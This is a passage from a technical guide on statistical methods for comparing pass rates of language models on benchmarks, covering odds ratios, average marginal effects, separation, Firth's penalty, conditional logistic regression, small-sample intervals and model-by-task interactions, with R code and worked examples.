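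Task effects cannot correct the comparison when runs are missing for reasons related to the outcome. For example, an evaluator might discard runs that hit a time limit. If model A times out mostly on attempts that were going to fail, its remaining runs overstate its success rate on that task, and comparing models within the task cannot reveal this bias. Timeouts should either count as failures for all models or appear in the data as a separate outcome.

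## How large is the difference in percentage points?

An odds ratio of 2.35 does not tell a buyer how many more tasks model A will complete than model B, because the answer depends on how often B passes. Multiplying B's odds by 2.35 and converting back to a probability gives:

| B passes | A passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 11.0% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 37.0% | 17.0 |
| 50% | 70.2% | 20.2 |
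| 80% | 90.4% | 10.4 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

A small change in log-odds changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times that amount, and $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4. Dividing a log-odds gap by four therefore gives an upper limit on the probability gap. Here $0.855/4 \approx 0.21$, so A's advantage is at most about 21 percentage points on any task.

Which of two improvements is larger can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or log-odds. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* compares models that must answer in one response with the same models in a workspace where they can run code and revise their work. The workspace raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 12.0% to 77.3%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter model from 62.7% to 98.7%. The small model gained more in points (65 against 36), but the large one gained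 more in log-odds (3.8 against 3.2). However, the large model failed only once in 75 attempts in the workspace, and a second failure would have reversed the order in log-odds.

### The average marginal effect

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so the matching summary of A's advantage is the gap in points averaged over tasks. It is usually known as the average marginal effect. Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss (2024), in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects for R and Python*, call it an average comparison, because economists also use "marginal effect" for the slope of a curve. The calculation has four steps:

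1. Fit the logit model with model and task effects.
2. Predict the probability of success on every task as if A had made all the runs.
3. Predict it again as if B had made all the runs.
4. Subtract the second prediction from the first on each task, and average the differences.

In the running example, this gives:

| Task | Predicted for A | Predicted for B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.25% | 79.75% | 10.5 |
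| Hard | 29.75% | 15.25% | 14.5 |
| Average | 60.0% | 47.5% | 12.5 |

In a balanced experiment, the average marginal effect always equals the raw difference between the two pass rates, because the fitted logit model reproduces each language model's total number of passes. The two can differ when the numbers of runs are unequal. In the unbalanced version of the example, A's raw pass rate is 8 points below B's, but the average marginal effect still favours A by 12.5 points.

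Arel-Bundock and colleagues warn that an average near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. The additive logit model cannot show this, because it gives the gap the same sign on every task. Evaluators should also look at the observed pass rates for each task.

### The standard error

The average marginal effect is a curved function of the estimated parameters, so its standard error does not appear in the regression output. The delta method, as *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R and Python code* (2020) explains, replaces the curve with its tangent line. The analyst computes how much the average gap changes when each parameter rises slightly. For the easy task's effect, this derivative is

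$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p_A(1-p_A) - p_B(1-p_B)\,\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.0880 - 0.1615) = -0.0368$$

The same formula gives 0.0399 for the hard task. The derivative for $b_A$ is the average of $p_A(1-p_A)$ over the two tasks, which is 0.1485. Let $g$ hold the three derivatives and $V$ the variances and covariances of the estimates, which the software reports:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.246 & 0.080 & -0.129 \\ 0.080 & 0.287 & -0.226 \\ -0.129 & -0.226 & 0.365 \end{pmatrix}$$

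The variance of the average gap is $g^{\top} V g = 0.0073$, so its standard error is 0.086, or 8.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 29 points. Because the experiment is balanced, we can check the variance with the binomial formula. The four cells have observed variances $p(1-p)$ of 0.09, 0.16, 0.21 and 0.1275. Dividing their sum by $2^2 \times 20$ again gives 0.0073.

Simulation avoids the calculus. One version draws a few thousand sets of parameters from a normal distribution centred on the estimates with covariance matrix $V$, computes the average gap for each set, and takes the standard deviation of those gaps. Another, the bootstrap, resamples the runs in each cell with replacement, refits the regression and repeats. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, expect the bootstrap to perform better than the delta method in most cases. It needs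 care with small cells, though, because if a model passed all its runs in a cell, every resample would also contain only passes, and the bootstrap would treat that cell as free of noise.

An analyst who ignores the task labels gets the same 12.5-point difference, but with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/40 + 0.475 \times 0.525/40} = 0.111$, or 11 points. The interval widens to between −9 and 34 points. Reducing the standard error to 8.6 points without using the labels would take two thirds more runs.

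In R, continuing from the earlier code:

```r
dA <- transform(d, model = factor("A", levels = c("B", "A")))
dB <- transform(d, model = factor("B", levels = c("B", "A")))
pA <- predict(fit, dA, type = "response")
pB <- predict(fit, dB, type = "response")
mean(pA - pB)                                   # 0.125

XA <- model.matrix(~ 0 + task + model, dA)
XB <- model.matrix(~ 0 + task + model, dB)
g  <- colMeans(pA * (1 - pA) * XA - pB * (1 - pB) * XB)
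sqrt(drop(t(g) %*% vcov(fit) %*% g))            # 0.086
```

The function `avg_comparisons` in the package of Arel-Bundock and colleagues automates these steps.

### Why the odds ratio changes when tasks are pooled

The gap between models A and B is 12.5 percentage points whether the analyst averages it over tasks or computes it from the totals. The odds ratio is 2.35 within tasks but only 1.66 for the totals, where A has 24 passes and 16 failures and B has 19 passes and 21 failures. Uneven sampling cannot explain this change, because each model ran 20 times on each task. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible and the difference in probabilities collapsible.

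Daniel and colleagues trace this to the curvature of the logit. An odds ratio of 2.35 on every task ties A's pass rate to B's by

$$p_A = \frac{2.35\,p_B}{1 + 1.35\,p_B}$$

B passes one task about 80% of the time and another about 15%, for an average of 47.5%. A's rates on the same two tasks average 60%, and comparing these averages gives the odds ratio of 1.66. On a single task that B passes 47.5% of the time, A would pass 68% of the time. A's average is lower than this because the curve of A's pass rate plotted against B's bends downwards.

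The effect grows with the spread in difficulty. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example with two groups of equal size whose odds of success differ tenfold. Treatment multiplies the odds by 5 in each group but by 4.1 overall. Daniel and colleagues spread difficulty over 20 units of log-odds, and an odds ratio of 10 at every level shrinks to 1.6 overall.

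Odds ratios from different evaluations are therefore hard to compare. Mood points out in *Logistic Regression* that omitted variables change them even when those variables are unrelated to the comparison, and *Log Odds and Ends* concludes that each combination of data and statistical model has its own odds ratio. For instance, adding a term for every scenario to the regression in *Lumen-bench* would probably have raised its odds ratio of 11.47 with no change in how the language models behaved.

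A shift in the odds ratio is also poor evidence of bias. In the balanced example, adding task effects raises the odds ratio from 1.66 to 2.35, even though the pooled comparison is fair. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* describes the mistake of inferring bias from such a shift in epidemiology, where researchers adjust for a supposed confounder because the estimate moved. The difference in percentage points is a better guide. Adding task effects leaves it at 12.5 in the balanced example but moves it from −8 to 12.5 in the unbalanced one, where the pooled comparison is unfair to A.

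Task effects can make the estimate look less precise, because they raise the standard error of the log odds ratio from 0.45 to 0.60. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) reports that this pattern long caused misunderstanding about whether adjustment is worthwhile. According to Daniel and colleagues, the two standard errors belong to different quantities. The estimate rises proportionally more than its standard error, from 0.51 to 0.86, so the z-score improves from 1.12 to 1.41. An analyst can also use the task effects to estimate the overall odds ratio, by averaging the predictions for each model and comparing the odds of the averages, 60% and 47.5%. The result is again 1.66, but the standard error of its logarithm falls from 0.45 to 0.35.

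### Which figure to report

*Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) distinguishes the interests of a single patient from those of a health service. The patient wants to know the effect for people with the same characteristics, while the service needs the average over everyone it treats. Evaluators face a similar choice:

| Question | Figure | Running example |
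|---|---|---|
| How many more points does A score on this set of tasks? | Average marginal effect | 12.5 points |
| How often will A pass a task, if B's pass rate on it is known? | Odds ratio within tasks | 2.35 |
| How does the result compare with a study that published only total scores as odds? | Pooled odds ratio | 1.66 |

The average marginal effect is the figure to lead with for most readers of a benchmark, but it depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. On a benchmark where B already passes 95% of runs at every task, the same odds ratio would correspond to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

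### The linear probability model

The linear probability model is an ordinary least-squares regression of the outcome, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, on the model and task labels. On the 80 runs of the running example, the coefficient for A is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The textbook standard error is 8.7 points, but it assumes that all runs have the same variance. The variance of a pass/fail outcome is $p(1-p)$, which ranges here from 0.09 to 0.21. The robust standard error, which is estimated from the residuals without assuming equal variances, is 8.6 points.

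The linear model gives its coefficients directly in percentage points. It can also be fitted to partial-credit scores, such as 0.7, which a binomial count cannot represent. It still works with a single run per model and task. In that case, a logit model with a separate effect for every task exaggerates the differences between models.

Apart from impossible predictions near 0% and 100%, the main objection to the linear probability model is that its estimated gap is a poor guide to the gap on a benchmark of different difficulty. Even if the true pattern is closer to a constant odds ratio, the coefficient is still a reasonable estimate of the average gap on the tasks tested.

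### The OSWorld-Science regressions

*OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, uses linear probability models to test whether an agent's way of working predicts success. The analysis covers 12 models on 128 tasks, with one run per pairing. Of the 1,530 available runs, 402 received full credit. Within a task, successful runs tended to use the command line for a larger share of their steps, with a median difference of 11 percentage points.

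That pattern could exist only because stronger models prefer the command line. The developers therefore regressed full credit on each measure of behaviour separately, with an effect for each model and each task. They clustered the standard errors by task because errors may be correlated across runs of the same task.

| Measure | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
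| Share of steps using the command line | +0.036 | 0.037 | 0.32 | 1,496 |
| Share of steps using the mouse | −0.067 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 1,496 |
| Share of replies with narration | +0.023 | 0.027 | 0.39 | 1,496 |
| Share of repeated replies | +0.148 | 0.085 | 0.08 | 1,496 |
| Share of output spent on thinking | −0.105 | 0.087 | 0.22 | 951 |

Each coefficient is the change in the probability of full credit as the share rises from 0 to 100%. An agent whose share of steps using the mouse was 10 percentage points higher would be 0.7 percentage points less likely to succeed. None of the results is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.01 for five tests. The developers conclude that the original pattern reflects which models succeed, not how a given model works.

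The regressions support that conclusion for the command line, where the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +11 points even for a change from no use to constant use. They are much less informative about thinking, where the interval runs from −28 to +7 points. Even a significant coefficient would not show that changing an agent's behaviour would change the result, because the behaviour also depends on how the run is going. For example, an agent in trouble may start clicking around.

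A logit model would have been a poor choice for these data. On 40 of the tasks no model received full credit, and on two every model did, so a third of the benchmark would have contributed nothing to a logit regression with task effects. The remaining tasks had at most 12 runs each.

### When the two approaches agree

In a balanced experiment, the linear and logit models both reproduce the raw difference in pass rates, so the choice between them affects only the predictions for individual tasks and, slightly, the standard error. In unbalanced data, the two models usually agree on the direction of an effect. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* reports the effect of the workspace under both models, adjusting for the amount of text generated. The linear estimate is +0.37 in probability (95% interval 0.24 to 0.50), and the logit estimate is +2.68 in log-odds (1.61 to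 3.75).

Tasks that every model fails can make linear and logit estimates disagree. In *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, Beck (2018) re-analysed a study of whether democracies choose more educated leaders, with an effect for each country. Some countries had never had a leader with a graduate degree. The linear model counted them as places where democracy makes no difference, while the logit model dropped them. The linear model put the effect of democracy on the chance of a graduate degree at 26.0 points with these countries and 29.5 without them, almost identical to the logit model's average marginal effect of 29.7. Beck considers either approach defensible and recommends reporting both.

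To compare benchmark scores, the average gap should include the tasks that every model fails, because these tasks count in the published totals and their gap is zero. In a balanced experiment, a gap of 15 points on the 86 OSWorld-Science tasks with mixed results would be $15 \times 86/128$, or about 10 points, on all 128.

The two methods also give different estimates when tasks have unequal numbers of runs, because the linear model gives more weight to tasks with more runs. If both models had run the easy task 100 times instead of 20, with the same pass rates, the linear estimate would fall to 10.8 points, while the logit predictions, averaged with equal weight on the two tasks, would give 12.1. An analyst could also get a run-weighted estimate from the logit model by averaging its predictions over runs.

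A companion paper, *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (Beck, 2018), compares the accuracy of the linear and logit models on simulated data with a numerical predictor. When success rates centred on 50% and each group had at least 20 observations, the two models' typical errors were within 8% of each other. With 100 groups of 20 and a median success rate of 12%, the linear model's error was 24% larger than the logit model's. With 100 groups of three and rates centred on 50%, it was about twice as large. Beck generated the data from a logit model, which favours the logit method, and used a refined version of that method. The results matter most to an evaluator who studies a numerical predictor, such as session length, on tasks that models rarely pass.

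## What happens when a task is always passed or always failed?

Suppose the running example gains a third task, which each model passes in all 20 of its runs. Raising the task effect $a_3$ brings both predicted probabilities closer to 1, so every increase improves the fit and no finite value is best. Statisticians call this separation. The third task adds $20 \log p_{A3} + 20 \log p_{B3}$ to the log-likelihood, and this approaches zero as $a_3$ grows, whatever the value of $b_A$. Only the first two tasks therefore affect the comparison, and the estimated gap stays at 0.855 with a standard error of 0.60. The same happens with a task that both models always fail, except that $a_3$ goes to minus infinity.

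The third task still affects the average gap in percentage points. Both models score 100% on it, so the gap falls from 12.5 points on two tasks to 8.3 on three. If model B had failed one of its 20 runs on this task, $a_3$ would be finite, but the task would add only about 7% to the information about $b_A$.

### Coefficients and warnings in the output

The best-fitting coefficient is infinite, so the software stops when the fit has almost stopped improving. For the third task, R's `glm` gives a coefficient of about 25, a standard error in the tens of thousands and a p-value close to 1. That p-value is for the hypothesis that B passes the task half the time, although B passed 20 times out of 20. The row for `modelA` is still correct.

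R may warn that "fitted probabilities numerically 0 or 1 occurred", or that the algorithm did not converge. The first warning appears only when a log-odds reaches about ±30, and the iterations often stop before that, so R may give no warning for a separated data set. It is safer to look for tasks and models whose totals are all passes or all failures, and for coefficients above about 10 with very large standard errors. Refitting with a stricter stopping rule also helps, because only an infinite estimate keeps growing.

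### When the model effect is infinite

If A passed every run on both tasks while B kept its 16 and 3 passes, the estimate of $b_A$ would be infinite. The analyst cannot ignore this problem, because $b_A$ is the quantity of interest. The data show that A is better but put no upper limit on the odds ratio. With several models, the problem affects only comparisons with the model that passed every run.

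An infinite model effect can also arise when no model and no task has a perfect or zero total:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Hard | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Raising $b_A$ and lowering $a_{\text{hard}}$ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged for A on the hard task and B on the easy one. It moves the prediction for A on the easy task closer to the observed 100%, and the prediction for B on the hard task closer to the observed 0%, so the fit keeps improving however large the change. With more models, the same thing happens whenever one group of models passes every run on some of the tasks and all the other models fail every run on the remaining tasks. A few more runs often produce an unexpected pass or failure that makes the estimate finite.

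### Why a larger effect can look less significant

The Wald test fails when $b_A$ is infinite. When A passes everything, its z-score is almost 0 and its p-value is almost 1. The likelihood-ratio test on the same data gives a statistic of 43.6 and a p-value below one in a billion.

The Wald test weakens well before that point. Hauck and Donner (1977), in *Wald's Test as Applied to Hypothesis in Logit Analysis*, showed that its statistic falls back to zero as the estimate moves far enough from the value under test. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, reworks their example, in which one group has 25 successes in 100 trials and the other has a varying number. The two tests can be compared by taking the square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic, which puts it on the same scale as a z-score:

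| Successes in the second group | Log-odds gap | Standard error | Wald z | Likelihood-ratio z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| 75 of 100 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 6.73 | 7.23 |
| 91 of 100 | 3.41 | 0.42 | 8.15 | 9.96 |
| 95 of 100 | 4.04 | 0.51 | 7.87 | 10.82 |
| 99 of 100 | 5.69 | 1.03 | 5.52 | 11.92 |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | infinite | 0 | 12.34 |

Beyond 91 successes, the standard error grows faster than the estimate, so the Wald statistic falls. With few failures left, the standard error is roughly one over the square root of their number, so going from five failures to one doubles it while the log-odds gap rises by only 40%. Yee proves that the likelihood-ratio statistic cannot fall in this way. In a two-by-two table, the Wald statistic can fall only if the log odds ratio is at least 2 (an odds ratio above 7), and the running example is far below that.

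With 100 trials per group, every p-value in the table is tiny, so the reversal has no practical effect. It matters in the small cells of a typical evaluation. If A passes 10 of 10 runs at one task and B passes 4 of 10, the Wald p-value is close to 1, while the likelihood-ratio test gives 0.0009. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways to distribute the 14 passes over the 20 runs, gives 0.011. The likelihood-ratio test overstates the evidence here because, like the Wald test, it relies on a large-sample approximation. With counts this small, the exact test is safer, although it tends to miss some real differences.

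### Confidence intervals for small counts

The normal-approximation interval for a single pass rate has the same weakness, since its width is zero after 10 passes in 10 runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators should stop using this interval for small evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating averages as normally distributed.) They simulated evaluations with true pass rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

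Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every pass rate $p$ that a z-test would not reject, with the standard error computed from $p$ itself instead of from the observed rate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The other is a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform distribution of pass rates. After $k$ passes in $n$ runs, this becomes a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$, and the interval covers its central 95%. For 10 passes in 10 runs:

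| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 72% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 72% to 99.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 69% to 100% |

The exact interval never covers too little, but it is usually wider than necessary.

A larger set of simulations supports the same choice. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested interval methods for evalstats, a Python package that analyses small evaluations. For pass/fail data with true pass rates between 2% and 98%, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate this often:

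| Number of items | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

Most of the shortfall in coverage comes from extreme pass rates. If a model passes 2% of items, about three quarters of all samples of 15 items contain no passes, and the normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width. The bootstrap fails for the same reason. The normal approximation did better on samples from real benchmark results, with 85% coverage at 15 items and 95% at 100.

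The two groups of simulations led to different recommendations for paired comparisons, where two models answer the same items once each. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that its false-positive rate rose to 9.4% at 100 items and prefers the Bonett-Price interval. This interval adds one to the number of items that only model A passed and one to the number that only model B passed, then applies a normal approximation.

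These methods assume independent items. The Wilson interval suits a single cell (repeated runs of one model on one task), but not runs pooled over several tasks when the aim is to generalise to new tasks. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

### Many tasks with few runs each

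Separation does not change the comparison of models when it affects only a task effect. Finite task effects can distort that comparison if there are many of them and each is estimated from only a few runs. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this incidental parameter problem in 1948.

In their classic example, which *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) reviews, measurements vary around a different mean for each unit but with the same variance. The analyst estimates each unit's mean from its own $n$ measurements and then computes the variance around these estimates. Each estimated mean lies closer to its own data than the true mean does, so the variance comes out too small by a fraction $1/n$. With two measurements per unit, the estimate is half the true variance, and adding more units does not correct the error.

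In a logit model with task effects, the gap between language models comes out too large. Suppose that A and B each attempt every task once. Tasks that both pass or both fail drop out, leaving $m_A$ tasks that only A passed and $m_B$ that only B passed. On each of these, the fitted probabilities of A and B must add up to the observed total of one pass. This forces $a_t = -b_A/2$, and A's fitted probability is

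$$p_A = \frac{e^{b_A/2}}{1+e^{b_A/2}}$$

A's fitted passes must also equal its observed passes, so $m_A = (m_A+m_B)\,p_A$. Solving for the gap gives

$$\hat b_A = 2\log\frac{m_A}{m_B}$$

If exactly one of the two models passes a task, the true probability that it was A is $e^{b_A}/(1+e^{b_A})$. With many tasks, $m_A/m_B$ therefore approaches $e^{b_A}$, and the regression's estimate of $b_A$ approaches $2b_A$. If only A passed 40 tasks and only B passed 20, the regression gives an odds ratio of 4, although the best estimate is 2.

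The bias shrinks as runs accumulate. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that it is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. For small gaps between language models, the inflation factor is $N/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the total number of runs at each task by all models together. The reported standard error is also too small, by a factor of $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$, which produces false positives even when the models are equally good. For two models and many tasks:

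| Runs per model at each task | Estimated gap divided by true gap | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.20 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 1.03 | 5.3% |

Because $N$ counts the runs of all models, estimates from seven models with one run each exaggerate small gaps by only 17%. Adding tasks does not reduce the bias and makes it more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) warns that such intervals can cover the true value far too rarely even in large samples. Adding runs to a fixed set of tasks avoids the problem. Beck argues that data of that kind strictly have no incidental parameter problem and that ordinary logit estimation is adequate for them.

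### The conditional likelihood

The task effects can be removed instead of estimated. Let $y$ be A's success count in $n_A$ runs at a task, and let $s$ be the total number of passes by both models, so that B has $s-y$ passes in $n_B$ runs. The probability of these two counts is

$$\binom{n_A}{y}\binom{n_B}{s-y}\frac{e^{a_t s}\,e^{b_A y}}{(1+e^{a_t+b_A})^{n_A}(1+e^{a_t})^{n_B}}$$

The task effect $a_t$ appears only in factors that do not depend on $y$ once $s$ is known. Dividing by the sum over all values of $y$ that give the same total cancels those factors:

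$$P(y \mid s) = \frac{\binom{n_A}{y}\binom{n_B}{s-y}\,e^{b_A y}}{\sum_u \binom{n_A}{u}\binom{n_B}{s-u}\,e^{b_A u}}$$

The product of these probabilities over tasks is the conditional likelihood, which conditional logistic regression maximises. If every run at a task passed or every run failed, only one value of $y$ is possible. Its probability is 1 for any $b_A$, so the task does not affect the estimate or make any parameter infinite. With one run per model on each task, a task that only A passed contributes $e^{b_A}/(1+e^{b_A})$, and the estimate of $b_A$ is $\log(m_A/m_B)$, without the factor of two.

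In the running example, the conditional estimate of the gap is 0.834, against 0.855 from the ordinary regression. The two are close because each task has 40 runs. R computes the conditional odds ratio for two models along with the exact test:

```r
mantelhaen.test(array(c(18, 16, 2, 4, 6, 3, 14, 17), c(2, 2, 2)),
                exact = TRUE)          # odds ratio 2.30, p-value 0.25
```

For more models or added conditions, the function `clogit` in the package `survival` accepts one row per run and a term `strata(task)`.

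If $b_A = 0$ and each model has one run per task, a task that only one model passed is equally likely to have been passed by A or B. The exact test is then McNemar's test, a coin-tossing calculation on $m_A$ and $m_B$. It is cautious, and Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In his simulations, the mid-p version raised the share of real differences detected from 28% to 33%, while false positives stayed at 2%.

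Conditioning does not estimate task effects, so it cannot be used to predict pass rates or express the gap in percentage points. The estimate of $b_A$ is also still infinite if A passes everything.

### Firth's penalty

The statistician David Firth proposed a correction in 1993 that keeps every estimate finite. It adds a term to the log-likelihood, using the matrices $X$ and $W$ that also give the standard errors:

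$$\ell^* = \ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(X^{\top}WX)$$

The weights in $W$ are $n\,p(1-p)$, which vanish as a probability approaches 0 or 1. The added term then goes to minus infinity, so the best estimate can no longer lie at the extreme. In practice, the penalty adds $h/2$ imaginary passes and $h/2$ imaginary failures to each cell, where $h$ is the cell's leverage, a measure between 0 and 1 of how strongly the cell determines its own fitted value. The leverages add up to the number of parameters.

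Take again the single task on which A passes 10 of 10 runs and B passes 4 of 10. By ordinary maximum likelihood, A's odds are 10/0 and the odds ratio is infinite. With two parameters for two cells, both leverages are 1, so Firth's penalty adds half a pass and half a failure to each cell:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{10.5/0.5}{4.5/6.5} = \frac{21}{0.69} = 30.3$$

The log odds ratio is now finite, at 3.41 with a standard error of 1.65. The Wald test gives a p-value of 0.04, while a likelihood-ratio test that includes the penalty gives 0.003. The Wald test is still a poor guide this close to the boundary. The odds ratio of 30.3 also depends heavily on the penalty, because the data alone set no upper limit on it. The likelihood-ratio test and the lower end of the interval therefore deserve more weight.

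Firth's penalty also reduces the ordinary bias of small samples. In the running example, it moves the gap from 0.855 to 0.80:

```r
library(brglm2)
update(fit, method = "brglmFit")       # modelA: 0.80
```

The penalty does not replace conditioning when there are many tasks with one run per model. It gives every task a finite effect, so tasks on which the two models agree influence the estimated gap between them. The estimate of a small gap is about 6% too large if the models agree on half of the tasks, and about 25% too small if they agree on three quarters. With ten or more runs per cell, this influence is slight.

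### An experiment with mostly all-or-none cells

Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, faced separation on a large scale. The experiment used 36 flawed R scripts, from under 10 to over 1,000 lines long. Seven models received the requested corrections either as a plain list or as comments that each gave a line number and quoted the code concerned. Each model attempted each task 13 times in each format, making 6,552 runs in all. The runs took place in June and July 2026, but in October Lamberti repeated many of those by the five locally run models because the software had cut off long prompts and answers.

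Quoting the code raised the rate of correct runs by 9 to 31 percentage points for four of the five local models. But in 81.9% of the 504 combinations of model, task and format, either all 13 runs were correct or none was. Lamberti states that a logistic mixed model, the usual choice for such data, "cannot be estimated here" because the likelihood has no finite maximum for those tasks.

That reason applies to a regression with a free parameter for each task. A mixed model treats the task effects as draws from a normal distribution and averages the likelihood over it, so a task with 26 correct runs out of 26 has no parameter of its own that could go to infinity. A wider distribution of difficulty fits the all-or-none tasks better but fits tasks with mixed results worse, so the estimated width can be finite. The 81.9% figure therefore does not show that the mixed model was impossible to fit.

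The statement is still correct for some comparisons. Claude Opus was correct in every run with both formats, so there is nothing to estimate. On the 18 longer scripts, the local model qwen3-coder was correct in all 234 runs with quoted code and in 113 of 234 with the plain list. Any ordinary logistic model, with or without random task effects, would give an infinite estimate of the format's effect on those scripts. A likelihood-ratio test would still work, and Firth's penalty would give a finite estimate.

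For Claude Sonnet, a logit model with task effects gives a finite estimate. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, all six of its failures came from one task, where it was correct in 12 of 13 runs with the plain list and 8 of 13 with quoted code. It always passed the other 35 tasks, so they don't affect the estimate. The log odds ratio for quoted code relative to the plain list is −2.0, with a standard error of 1.2, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.16. Because the estimate rests on one task, it is a weak basis for a general conclusion about the format.

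Mixed models often run into numerical problems when accuracy is near 100%, even when a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) planned to use mixed logistic regressions but switched to chi-squared tests where high accuracy kept the software from converging.

Lamberti's main analysis used a sign-flipping test instead of a logit model. It averaged the 13 runs in each cell, took the difference between the two formats on each task, and compared the average difference with the averages obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the 36 differences. As a check, Lamberti fitted a linear probability model to the single runs, with a random difficulty and a random format effect for each task. The two analyses led to the same decision about correctness for every model they could test.

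The linear model has no infinite estimates, but the runs may still contain too little information to estimate its random effects well. Lamberti fitted 89 linear mixed models to correctness and answer length, and 42 ended with a variance of zero or a perfect correlation between the random effects, mostly because many tasks had identical results in both formats.

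## What if models succeed on different tasks, or runs are not independent?

The additive model gives A the same advantage over B, in log-odds, on every task. This nearly holds in the running example, where the gap is 0.81 on the easy task and 0.89 on the hard one, but it can fail badly. Suppose that A is good at database work and B at interface design, and each makes 20 runs at one task of each kind:

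| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Interface | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Both | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The totals are equal, so the additive estimate of $b_A$ is zero. The fitted model predicts 12 passes in every cell, although no cell has 12. A leads by 40 percentage points on the database task and trails by 40 on the interface task, an odds ratio of 6 in each direction.

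The average difference between A and B is zero on these two tasks, but it depends on the mix of tasks. On a benchmark with three such database tasks for every interface task, A would score 70% and B 50%. The average is also a poor guide for a buyer who needs only one kind of work, or who could pass 80% of tasks by sending each one to the model that does better on it.

### Testing for an interaction

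To allow different gaps on different tasks, the analyst adds an interaction term to the equation:

$$\text{logit}(p_{mt}) = a_t + b_m + d_{mt}$$

With $M$ models and $T$ tasks, this adds $(M-1)(T-1)$ parameters. The larger model reproduces every cell exactly, so the likelihood-ratio statistic for the interaction is simply the deviance of the additive model. A cell with 16 passes where the fit predicts 12 contributes

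$$2\left[16\log\tfrac{16}{12} + 4\log\tfrac{4}{8}\right] = 3.66$$

and a cell with 8 passes contributes 3.24. The four cells add up to 13.8 on one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.0002. In the running example the deviance is 0.004 and the p-value is 0.95. With the earlier R code, the test is:

```r
anova(fit, update(fit, . ~ . + task:model), test = "Chisq")
```

An interaction can appear without any change in the estimated model effect. If A had passed 16 easy and 8 hard runs, and B 18 easy and 1 hard, the totals for each model and each task would match the running example. The estimate of $b_A$ would still be 0.855, with a p-value of 0.16. But B would now be ahead on the easy task, and the interaction statistic would be 6.5, with a p-value of 0.01.

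The chi-squared approximation needs several expected passes and failures in each cell. When the expected counts are smaller, the analyst can simulate counts from the fitted additive model and see how often their deviance exceeds the observed deviance. With one run per cell, no test can distinguish a full set of model-by-task interactions from chance. Ten models and 500 tasks would require 4,491 interaction parameters. Evaluators therefore usually test coarser interactions, such as those between model and task category, or between model and harness.

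### Two models that swap ranks

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, tested whether the best model depends on the harness. (MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token.) The experiment used 413 software issues from SWE-bench-Live. The main test covered three open-weight models in four harnesses, with 4,943 usable runs. The equation has an effect for each issue, model and harness, plus an interaction between model and harness:

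$$\text{logit}(p_{tmh}) = a_t + b_m + c_h + d_{mh}$$

A conditional likelihood removes the issue effects. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the interaction was 229.43 on $(3-1)(4-1) = 6$ degrees of freedom, far larger than expected by chance.

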